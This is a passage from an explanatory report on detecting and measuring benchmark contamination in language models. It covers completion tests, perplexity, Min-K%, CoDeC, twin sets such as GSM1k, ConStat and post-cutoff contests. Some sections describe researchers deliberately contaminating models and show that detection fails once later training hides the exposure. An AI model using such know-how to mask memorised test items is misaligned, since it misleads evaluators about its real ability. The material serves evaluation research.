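Short endings are easier to recall as well as easier to guess, so this pattern alone does not show that the flags are false. Better evidence comes from the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. All seven models were released before the 2026 exam, although three could have seen the 2025 problems. With 40% or 60% of each problem in the prompt, exact match flagged none of the problems. With 80%, it flagged 8.6% across all the models, and 6.2% when Anand counted only AIME 2026. ROUGE-L was less reliable, flagging 2.1% with 60% of the problem in the prompt (6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 13.1% with 80%.

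If the cut comes late, a model may be able to guess the rest of a problem it has never seen. The first 80% of the 32-word ferry problem ends at "How many", and the remaining seven words, "cars does it carry in a week", are a natural guess. In an AIME problem, an 80% cut may leave only the stock request to find m+n.

Anand had predicted that stock phrases would account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for 21%. More often, the start of the problem determined how it would end. Other models can guess such endings too, so Anand counted a flag as specific to one model only if models from other families had a median ROUGE-L below 0.5 on the same problem. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flag rate at the 60% cut from 22.6% to 11.4%, and Olmo 3's from 8.0% to 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% at all three cuts, so some of its recall is real. However, the rule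 discards a true flag if several families trained on the same leaked problem and all recall it.

The test also seems to miss exposure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of MATH-500 exactly in Wu and colleagues' test, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it, completed only 2.6%. Fine-tuning may have removed the tendency to continue a question word for word without removing whatever help the earlier exposure gives. Anand did not measure that help, so a false negative is likely but not proven. For Olmo 3, the flags did not correspond to the matches found in its predecessor's training data. The test flagged 1 of 28 problems that appeared in the web text and 16 of 163 with no match.

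### A procedure for completion tests

Anand's recommendations lead to the following routine:

1. Cut each problem at 40% and at 60% of its words. Leave out problems with fewer than 15 words remaining, or report them separately. At the 60% cut, this keeps 160 of the 500 problems in MATH-500.
2. Give the model the first part as raw text, without a chat template, and use greedy decoding.
3. Count exact matches after normalising spacing and notation. If ROUGE-L is also used, report it separately.
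4. Run the same test on problems of a similar style published after the model's training cutoff, and report how many it flags. Zero flags on 60 problems still leaves room for a true false positive rate of about 5%.
5. Run models from other families on the benchmark problems, and report how many flags remain after excluding endings that those models also reproduce.
6. Report the flag rate by number of words left.

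A high rate that holds up under these checks is strong evidence of exposure, but a low rate does not rule out exposure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends recording the kind of leak tested for and the assumed level of access to the model. The record should also include the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

### Naming the benchmark and asking about its items

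Guided completion adds the benchmark's name and split to the prompt. For example, the tester might say that the text comes from the GSM8K test split, give the start of a problem and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu, who proposed the method, compare the result with that from a general instruction that names no dataset. If the name helps the model reproduce the ending, the model has probably seen the text labelled as part of that benchmark. The test depends on that label, but a developer who fine-tunes on test items can easily remove it, as Lan and colleagues point out, and copies of MATH problems on forums never had it.

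A more thorough form of direct questioning tries different prompts until the model reproduces material it has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a problem report in a public Python project. The model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the result. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details of the task out of another model. A judge model rated each reply for signs of contamination, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the task in the strongest cases. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

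The models questioned were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and OpenAI found strong signs of exposure in all of them. The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini received only a task identifier and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the changed line numbers. This is hard to explain without exposure to the task.
- GPT-5.2 received part of the task description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It supplied the exact condition used in the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned.
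- Claude quoted a code comment and the lines below it that the fix had removed. The prompt had already described the change, and older copies of the project contain the same lines, so this shows that Claude knew the project's code but not necessarily the benchmark task.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence of exposure, and it gives no results from asking the same questions about tasks the models could not have seen. The examples therefore show that some exposure occurred, but not how common it was or how much it raised scores. For mathematics, a tester could give the model a contest's year and problem number and ask for the text, but should also try the same prompts on a contest held after the training cutoff.

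OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty grading. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The two problems reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that requires a detail missing from the task description. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

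OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had produced fewer and weaker signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on its public tasks later rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The speed of that rise doesn't show how much of it came from better programming and how much from new exposure.

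### Perplexity and n-gram accuracy

Token probabilities let a tester detect familiarity that is too weak to produce an exact copy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the *i*-th token given the tokens before it. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.92. If training on the text raises the last probability to 0.8, the perplexity falls to 1.14.

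Low perplexity alone proves little, because simple texts are easy to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of every benchmark item and compared perplexity on the original and paraphrased solutions. They also measured n-gram accuracy by cutting each item at five random places and counting how often the model's next *n* tokens matched the text exactly. N-gram accuracy needs only text output, so it works on some models whose probabilities are unavailable.

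The statistic is the percentage drop in performance from the original text to the paraphrases. If a model predicts 38.47% of 5-grams correctly in the original training split and 21.52% in the paraphrases, the drop is 16.95 points, or 44% of the original figure. ChatGPT's paraphrases may be easier or harder to predict in general, so Xu and colleagues subtract the drop on the test split from the drop on the training split. A large positive difference suggests the model trained on the training split, and a clearly negative difference suggests it trained on the test split. About half of the 31 open models they examined appeared to have used training-split data.

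The subtraction also cannot detect a leak that affected both splits equally, because the two drops cancel and the result looks the same as for a model that saw neither. Results for individual items, such as the MATH test problems that Qwen-1.8B continued correctly at every tested point, can still reveal such a leak.

### Min-K%

Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the *k*% of tokens that the model rated least likely. In the four-token example with *k* = 25, it uses only the last token, whose log probability rises from −2.3 to −0.2 after training. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few unlikely words, while a memorised one does not. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score to account for the probabilities of the other possible tokens.

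Researchers usually judge such tests by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen training item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which such tests scored barely above 50% on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The experiments compared training documents with held-out documents from the same collection. Most training documents had appeared in training only about once, and many held-out documents closely resembled training ones.

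Some published results look much better because the seen texts are older than the unseen ones. Texts from different periods differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them without using the model. The same problem arises when a tester compares old MATH problems with problems from this year's contest. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that both versions of Min-K% also become less reliable on paraphrases.

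### Preference for the published order

Oren and colleagues devised a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in other orders. The tester joins the items into one long text, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this for many random orders. If the order of the items is arbitrary and the model has not been exposed to the benchmark, the published order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more probable than all of 999 shuffled ones.

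Braun considers this the most statistically careful test that doesn't require the training data, because the false positive rate follows from the shuffling itself. But it detects only training on the benchmark as a file. It would probably miss a model trained on a reworded or rearranged copy, or on MATH problems collected one at a time from forum pages, where the published order is lost. The test also requires the order to be arbitrary. AIME problems run roughly from easy to hard, so a model might assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the exam.

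### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, uses the effect of examples in the prompt. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reason that another item from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next one, because it shows the style and format. A model that has memorised the dataset learns nothing from the extra item, which may even interfere with its recall. The test has four steps:

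1. Measure the average log probability of the tokens in an item on its own.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the average fell.
4. Repeat for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which it fell.

Zawalski and colleagues tested models with published training data. Their method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. This test was somewhat generous because the two groups also differed in kind. The seen datasets were parts of large pretraining collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. In a cleaner check, the researchers fine-tuned four models on particular datasets, and the score for each of those datasets rose above 90%.

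A score above 80% is treated as a warning sign of overlap with the training data. Scores on most unseen datasets are below 20%, but some reach 60%, so a tester should compare several models on the same dataset. A stable score takes about 100 items, so a single year of AIME is too small.

CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of data, so a high score does not prove that the test items leaked. The model may instead have trained on the test task. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a Pythia model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. A model that legitimately trained on the GSM8K training split might therefore look contaminated on the test split.

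Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to check two mathematics benchmarks before training small models on them:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 34.9 | 51.2 |
| Falcon 3 3B Instruct | 78.1 | 70.8 |

Pythia's training data predates both benchmarks, so its scores are a baseline. The newer models are clearly more familiar with this material, but none reaches 80%. Senatorov and colleagues infer that models can solve much of their MATH test set by recall, but these scores don't support so strong a conclusion. Their GSM8K collection also has about 7,000 problems, most of which must come from the official training split, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the test split leaked.

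### How later training hides exposure

A model can still benefit from having seen test questions even when that exposure becomes harder to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on half of the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The training set paired these questions with solutions from a stronger model and also included ordinary training data. They then applied ten detection methods to test whether they could distinguish the trained half from the other half. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the methods could not rely on differences in style or date.

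At first, some methods worked fairly well. Simple measures such as Min-K% had an average AUC of about 73%, and a method that compares the model with a reference model reached 89%. After 156 further steps of GRPO training on clean problems, a short run by current standards, the simple measures were close to guessing.

The contaminated model still benefited from the leak after reinforcement learning on clean data. It averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data in both stages.

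The limit on probability changes in Wu and colleagues' account of random rewards also seems to weaken detection after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested a detector based on average log probability, which had an AUC of 75% before reinforcement learning. GRPO lowered the AUC by 14.2 points with the limit and by 2.2 points without it, and a related training method showed the same pattern. They also give a mathematical explanation, but it assumes that reinforcement learning includes the benchmark questions, so the experiment is better evidence for the case they tested.

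Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models that already reasoned at length, using only benchmark questions with worked reasoning. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. None of the ten detection methods reached an average AUC above 66% on any of the four models. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of the questions, so there was little of the difference that detection depends on. The methods also had to use the models' own answers, because an outsider would not have the reasoning text used in training.

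### Detectors from 2026

Newer methods use signs other than exact wording. Lan and colleagues propose the Zero-CoT Probe, which makes a model answer without writing any reasoning, because working through a problem can hide that the model has memorised the answer. Some problems are easy to solve without written reasoning, so they compare the model's score on the original problems with its score on reworded copies with different numbers, for which a memorised answer is wrong.

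Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on problems from the MATH training split, which its developers say they used. Answering without reasoning, the model solved 49.3% of the original problems and 43.1% of reworded problems with the same numbers, but only 31.3% of those with new numbers. On GSM1K, a newer set written to resemble GSM8K, it solved 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of those with new numbers. The probe also worked on models they fine-tuned on paraphrases of half a benchmark. It indicated contamination for that half and gave little or no sign of it for the other.

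This is promising for detecting reworded leaks, which completion tests miss. Lan and colleagues convert the statistical significance of the gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1, which they also present as a measure of severity. But significance depends on the number of problems as well as the size of the gap, so a small gap on a large benchmark can score close to 1. Reporting the gap itself is more informative. On commercial services, the tester can only ask the model not to reason, and Lan and colleagues expect such requests to become less effective.

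Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for contamination from reinforcement learning in a model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They measure how far the activations move when key details of a question are blanked out and when the question is reworded. For questions used in training, removing details caused larger shifts and rewording caused smaller ones. On one model, the method had an AUC of 80% and detected 46% of the training problems at a false positive rate of 5%.

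Those figures come from 30 training problems and 30 problems from AIME 2026, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to one or two problems. The two groups also differ in source and date, so the method may partly detect AIME's style. Positive results can be fragile. When Braun tried to control for such differences using a different measure of activations, one comparison gave *p* = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty of the correction. The method also failed to detect contamination that researchers had introduced deliberately.

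## Comparing scores on old and new problems

Tests for exposure show whether a model recognises a benchmark, but not how much of its score comes from having seen it. Giving the model new, equally hard problems measures this more directly. If it solves 80% of the old problems and 70% of the new ones, about 10 points of its old score did not carry over to the new problems. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models. It can also reveal the effect of leaked problems that text matching misses because they were reworded.

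A model's score can drop on new problems for several reasons. The model may have memorised items from the old benchmark, or its developer may have kept the training run that scored best on it. The drop is evidence for either explanation only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. New problems commonly come from three sources, and each holds different factors constant.

| Source of new problems | What stays the same | What may differ |
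|---|---|---|
| A twin set, written to imitate the old one | Style, topics and intended difficulty | Actual difficulty, and the quality of the answer key |
| Altered copies of the old problems | The method, and often the story | Difficulty of the arithmetic |
| Contests held after the model's training cutoff | Format and intended contestants | Difficulty and mix of topics from year to year |

### How large a drop has to be

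When two sets contain different problems, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 old problems and 75% on 500 new ones. The standard errors, from the formula given earlier, are 1.8 and 1.9 points, which combine to 2.6. The 5-point drop is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96.

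A fall from 90% to 80% between two 30-problem sets is much weaker evidence, though it looks worse. The combined standard error is 9.1 points, so the drop is 1.1 standard errors. Each set would need about 96 problems, more than three years of AIME, for a drop of that size to be statistically significant.

A tester can detect smaller drops with altered copies, because each problem can be compared with its own original. Suppose a model solves 35 of 500 problems only in the original form and 10 only in the altered form. Its score falls by 25 problems, or 5 points, as in the example above. If the alteration made no difference, each of those 45 problems would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √45, or 6.7 problems. The same 5-point drop is therefore 3.7 standard errors.

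### GSM1k, a twin for GSM8K

The best-known twin set is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned its 1,205 word problems to match GSM8K. They estimated the number of steps in each GSM8K problem by counting the calculator marks in its solution. They then asked human writers for new problems with the same mix of step counts, each time showing them three GSM8K examples with the required number of steps. The writers did not use language models.

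The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. This step removes mistakes, but it probably also removes some of the hardest problems. A quality audit then reduced the set to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and models often do worse with larger numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to match the two sets on answer size.

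Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% for guessing, a difference that could easily be chance.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each set. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
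- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, and found almost no difference between the sets. This is probably the weakest check, since such models solve few problems of either kind.

If anything, GSM1k seems slightly easier than GSM8K, so a large drop in scores on GSM1k is unlikely to be due to harder problems. However, a small effect of memorisation could go unnoticed.

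### Which models dropped

Every model answered the GSM8K and GSM1k problems with five random GSM8K training problems in the prompt. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points, according to Zhang and colleagues. A drop from 70% to 62% would be about four standard errors.

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did substantially worse on GSM1k. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

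A drop of 2 points is only about one standard error, so the evidence for many individual models is weak. A consistent pattern within a family strengthens the evidence only somewhat, because models in a family often share training data and were all tested on the same two problem sets. The comparison between families is more convincing, because if GSM1k were simply harder, scores should also have dropped for models of similar ability from other developers.

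Even the models with inflated scores could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times larger.

The leading models' scores may have held steady because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If a model can solve 95% of GSM8K unaided, memorising the whole test split would add at most 5 percentage points, so a steady score does not show that the model never saw the problems.

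These results cover models available up to July 2024. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. Equal scores on the two sets are therefore weaker evidence than before that a model didn't train on the older problems.

### Whether familiarity with the text predicts the drop

If memorised test items caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also assign the highest probability to GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues measured this as each model's log probability for the GSM8K test split, divided by the number of characters so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was 0.36 (*p* = 0.03).

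The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as *r*², which would imply a much stronger correlation of 0.6. The correlation is more likely 0.36, because the main text gives that number as the correlation itself, and the paper's value for Kendall's τ, 0.29, is closer to what a correlation of 0.36 would normally produce. If so, familiarity with the text accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of drops.

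The exceptions suggest other causes for the drops. A version of Mistral 7B called Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned relatively low probability to the GSM8K text. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K solutions but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the text, and their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems, but their scores barely dropped. Training on the test task could also produce a drop without any leaked problems.

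### ConStat's test against other models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect. A model is contaminated if its benchmark score is higher than its performance on similar problems would predict, whatever the reason. A model that trained on the test items but does equally well on new ones would not count as contaminated. The usual definition concerns what the training data contains, so "inflation" is a clearer name for what *ConStat* measures.

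Their method does not need the new problems to be equally hard, because it uses other models to correct for difficulty:

1. Choose a set of reference models and a second benchmark that tests the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Score the reference models on both benchmarks and sort each list of scores. Pair the lowest score on one list with the lowest on the other, the second-lowest with the second-lowest, and so on.
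3. Fit a smooth curve, *H*, through these pairs. It converts a score on the second benchmark into the expected score on the original.
4. Calculate the inflation, δ = *S* − *H*(*R*), where *S* is the tested model's score on the original benchmark and *R* is its score on the second one.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled problems and reference models, to find how much δ varies by chance.

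In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the original, which is evidently harder. The model scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

The kind of score inflation the test can find depends on the second benchmark. Reworded copies show whether a model depends on exact wording, and new problems in the same style show whether it depends on the particular test items. A different benchmark for the same skill can also show whether training was aimed at one benchmark's format. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the reworded copies and the new problems, and used the multiple-choice set MathQA as the alternative to GSM8K.

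None of the reference models depended on exact wording. Tests on new GSM8K-style problems suggested that Mistral 7B's score of 39.0% was inflated by an estimated 8.3 points, with a lowest plausible value of 4.5 points. The estimated inflation was 5.4 points for Qwen 1.5 4B and about 9 points for each of three models from the top of a public leaderboard.

The comparison with MathQA gave larger estimates of inflation but is weaker evidence of memorization. It put the inflation in Phi-2's 58.9% GSM8K score at an estimated 36.4 points. However, the MathQA test required the model to choose an answer immediately, whereas GSM8K let it write out its working. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the Phi models' training in step-by-step reasoning helped them only on GSM8K.

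The two studies agree about Mistral 7B but not fully about Phi-2. Phi-2's score dropped on GSM1k, but it showed no significant inflation when tested on new problems written by GPT-4 Turbo. One possible reason is that Microsoft trained Phi models partly on synthetic text, which may have made problems written by a language model easier for them. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that a model will probably find its own synthetic problems easier.

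ConStat can only measure inflation relative to the reference models. If they all gained 5 points from leaked problems, a tested model with the same gain would look normal. Removing suspicious models from the reference set, as Dekoninck and colleagues did with Mistral 7B, helps but cannot correct for a leak that affected every model about equally.

### Altered copies: memory or added difficulty?

Reworded problems are nearly as difficult as the originals, but comparing scores on the two misses much of the inflation caused by training on test items. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K test items and found that, where both tests could be compared, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new problems as with reworded ones. The training also helped the models solve reworded versions of the test items, but not other problems.

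Changing the numbers in the problems is a stronger test. Srivastava and colleagues turned MATH problems into small programs that generate a new version with slightly different numbers for each evaluation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results suggested substantial contamination of MATH, even in the leading models of early 2024.

A drop in score on such copies could also come from harder arithmetic. In the original ferry problem, the last step is 46 × 18. With 9 crossings a day, except 5 on Sunday, and 20 cars per crossing, it becomes 59 × 20, which is easier. With 17 crossings a day, except 13 on Sunday, and 47 cars per crossing, it becomes 115 × 47, which a model might get wrong even if it had never seen the original. In harder problems, new numbers can also remove a shortcut or leave the problem without a solution.

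Altered copies can also understate the effect of exposure. *MathArena* argues that the copies need the same reasoning as the originals, so a model that has memorised the method still has an advantage. A small drop in score from the originals to the copies therefore does not rule out exposure.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model does worse on new problems because it memorized the old ones or because the new ones are harder. If a model gives the original answer, 828, to a ferry problem with new numbers, it has probably recalled the original, whereas arithmetic mistakes should give scattered answers. The tester can also make several versions with numbers of similar size, including some easier ones. If the original is no easier than the other versions but the model does clearly better on it, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

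It also helps to make the same changes to problems the model has not seen, as Lan and colleagues did with GSM1k. Their model's score dropped far less there than on MATH training problems, which supports memorization as the explanation for the larger drop. But GSM1k is an imperfect control, because its problems are easier than MATH's and changing their numbers may be less likely to spoil them.

### Contests held after the cutoff

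A model released before a contest cannot have copied the problems from the contest itself. *MathArena* tests models within a few days of each contest, often within hours, and marks any model released after the contest as a possible contamination risk. It also compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If the top 1% of contestants scored lower in 2025, for instance, a model at that level should score lower too.

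Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The gaps were much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and may appear less often in training data.

For a single model, a 10-point gap between two AIME years is not significant, as the earlier example showed. The 40-point gap is about three standard errors even under the least favourable assumptions about the scores. The pattern across models suggests training-data overlap, but all the models were tested on the same 60 problems, so an unusually easy or hard exam would affect all their scores.

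Using human results to adjust for difficulty also accounts only for what people find hard. Across the project's 2025 contests, models averaged 69% in number theory and 49% in combinatorics (counting problems), so an exam with more combinatorics could lower models' scores without lowering contestants' scores. The contrast with HMMT is therefore useful, because an explanation based on difficulty alone would have to account for a large gap in one contest and a small one in the other.

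The 2025 results also showed that a model could score well without having seen the exam. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, scored 81.7% on the February 2025 exam, close to the 84.4% achieved by the top 1% of contestants.

Problems in a new contest may resemble ones that are already online. The project used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were on question-and-answer sites such as Math Stack Exchange. For example, the first AIME problem closely resembled a Quora question about which number bases *b* make 9*b* + 7 divisible by *b* + 7.

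The eight problems make up more than a quarter of the exam. *MathArena* says they were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models that would have solved them anyway, but a weaker model could gain more from having seen them. The search may also have missed other versions, so testers should search for each new problem before treating it as unseen.

The published margins of error are also too narrow for comparing years. The project asks each model for four answers per problem and calculates the error as if the 120 answers came from separate problems. GPT-5's 95.0% on AIME 2025, for example, has a margin of 3.9 points. But a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. If the four answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong, the margin would be 7.8 points, so the appropriate margin for a different set of 30 problems is between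 the two.

GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the February 2026 HMMT, the same as on AIME 2026. With such contests nearly exhausted, *Beyond Benchmarks* describes several harder replacements:

| Test | What it contains | Best score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | 12 contest problems from 2025 that defeated every model tried that August | 80% |
| USAMO 2026 | Six proofs from the US olympiad | 98% |
| ArXivMath | 103 questions from the abstracts of new research papers | 74% |
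| BrokenArXiv | 87 false statements that the model should decline to prove | 72% |
| ArXivLean | 41 research results to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language | 17% |

Models released in 2026 may have trained on Apex problems. Apex also understates how good the original models were, because it consists of problems those models had failed, so part of any later improvement comes from this selection. For ArXivMath, the project switches off web search, since the answers are in public papers, and adds questions every month.

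### Faults in new and private sets

Errors in a new benchmark's answer key can look like evidence that a model memorised the old problems. If 5% of the new answers are wrong, a model that can solve 80% of the problems will score about 76%. An old benchmark may have fewer errors, because many people have had time to find them.

Errors can be common even in benchmarks written by experts, such as FrontierMath, which Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In June 2026, its makers corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12 (42% in total), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some corrections may not have changed the answer, but where the old answer key was wrong, a correct solution would have been marked wrong. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable.

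Keeping a set private prevents models from finding the answers on the web, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to notice. Private sets can also be expensive. *MathArena* notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributions.

Some developers may also have more access to the problems than others. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Even without such an arrangement, testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers would train on GSM1k questions received this way, but they held back a few extra problems in case any did.

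*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hiding a benchmark's test data does not prevent saturation, which it defines as the scores of the top five models being too close to separate reliably. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were highly saturated by this measure, and saturation did not differ significantly between public and private benchmarks.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks really saturated half as often as public ones, about 25% of the time instead of 50%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the private benchmarks would look no better than the public ones.

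A private set can saturate without contamination, because models can learn to solve its problems even if the set never enters their training data. The result from Akhtar and colleagues is therefore a reason to keep adding harder problems, but not evidence that private sets fail to protect against memorised answers.

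## Estimating how much exposure changed a score

To measure how much exposure to test problems changed a model's score, a researcher needs to know how the same model would have scored without the exposure. Finding a test problem in the training data is not enough, because the model might have solved it anyway or forgotten it by the end of training. The researcher cannot get that score from the clean-subset comparison described earlier if the leaked problems are easier or harder than the rest.

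Researchers can estimate how much exposure changes a score by planting contamination. They add test items to the training data a known number of times and compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical model trained without them. They can also use a single model, choosing at random which items to add and which to hold out. Random choice makes the two groups about equally hard, so a difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the exposure.

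Singh and colleagues call planting items during pretraining from scratch perhaps the most direct way to measure the effect, but point out that it is expensive. The expense limits researchers to small models. Planting items during fine-tuning is cheaper and works on larger models, but it gives weaker evidence about the effect of a few copies scattered through a pretraining corpus.

### Copies of MATH in small models

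Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal amount (the best use of a fixed computing budget). The copies replaced web text, so adding them didn't change the total amount of training.

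Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test set scored about the same as clean ones. Scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 21% of the smallest model's. A web corpus is very unlikely to contain so much of one benchmark, and 100 copies should not be treated as a general threshold.

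The gains disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Scores on these versions were between 0.00% and 0.04% regardless of the number of copies, so the models had memorised text without learning any mathematics. However, clean models scored no better, and models this weak could not have used a partly remembered method. The result may therefore not hold for a model that can already solve many of the problems.

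### Temperature and solution length

To reproduce a memorised solution by sampling, a model has to draw the right token at every step. If each right token has a probability of 0.99, the chance of reproducing a 100-token solution is 37%, and the chance for a 400-token solution is 1.8%. Greedy decoding reproduces the solution as long as the memorised token is the most probable one at every step.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer. For models trained on 1,000 copies, it cut scores by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of about 400 tokens.

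They describe this with an equation for the model's loss on the *t*-th token of a solution, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that token:

*L*ₜ ≈ *E* + *A* · *t*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is the loss that remains however far into the solution the model gets, *A* is the additional loss at the start, and *α* is how quickly that additional loss shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a whole solution of *T* tokens:

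*P*(*T*) ≈ exp(−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−*α*) − 1)/(1 − *α*))

If *E* is clearly above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is below 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. With heavy contamination, *α* can exceed 1, and the chance then levels off at about exp(−*A*/(*α* − 1)). The probability the model assigns to each next token of the solution approaches 1 so quickly that the model can complete even a very long solution.

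Schaeffer and colleagues suggest testing for contamination by scoring a model at several temperatures. A drop in score at high temperatures would prove little by itself, because uncontaminated models also do worse there. The test could also miss a model that has memorized only the final answer, which on AIME is a few tokens long.

### Whether one copy is worth unlimited compute

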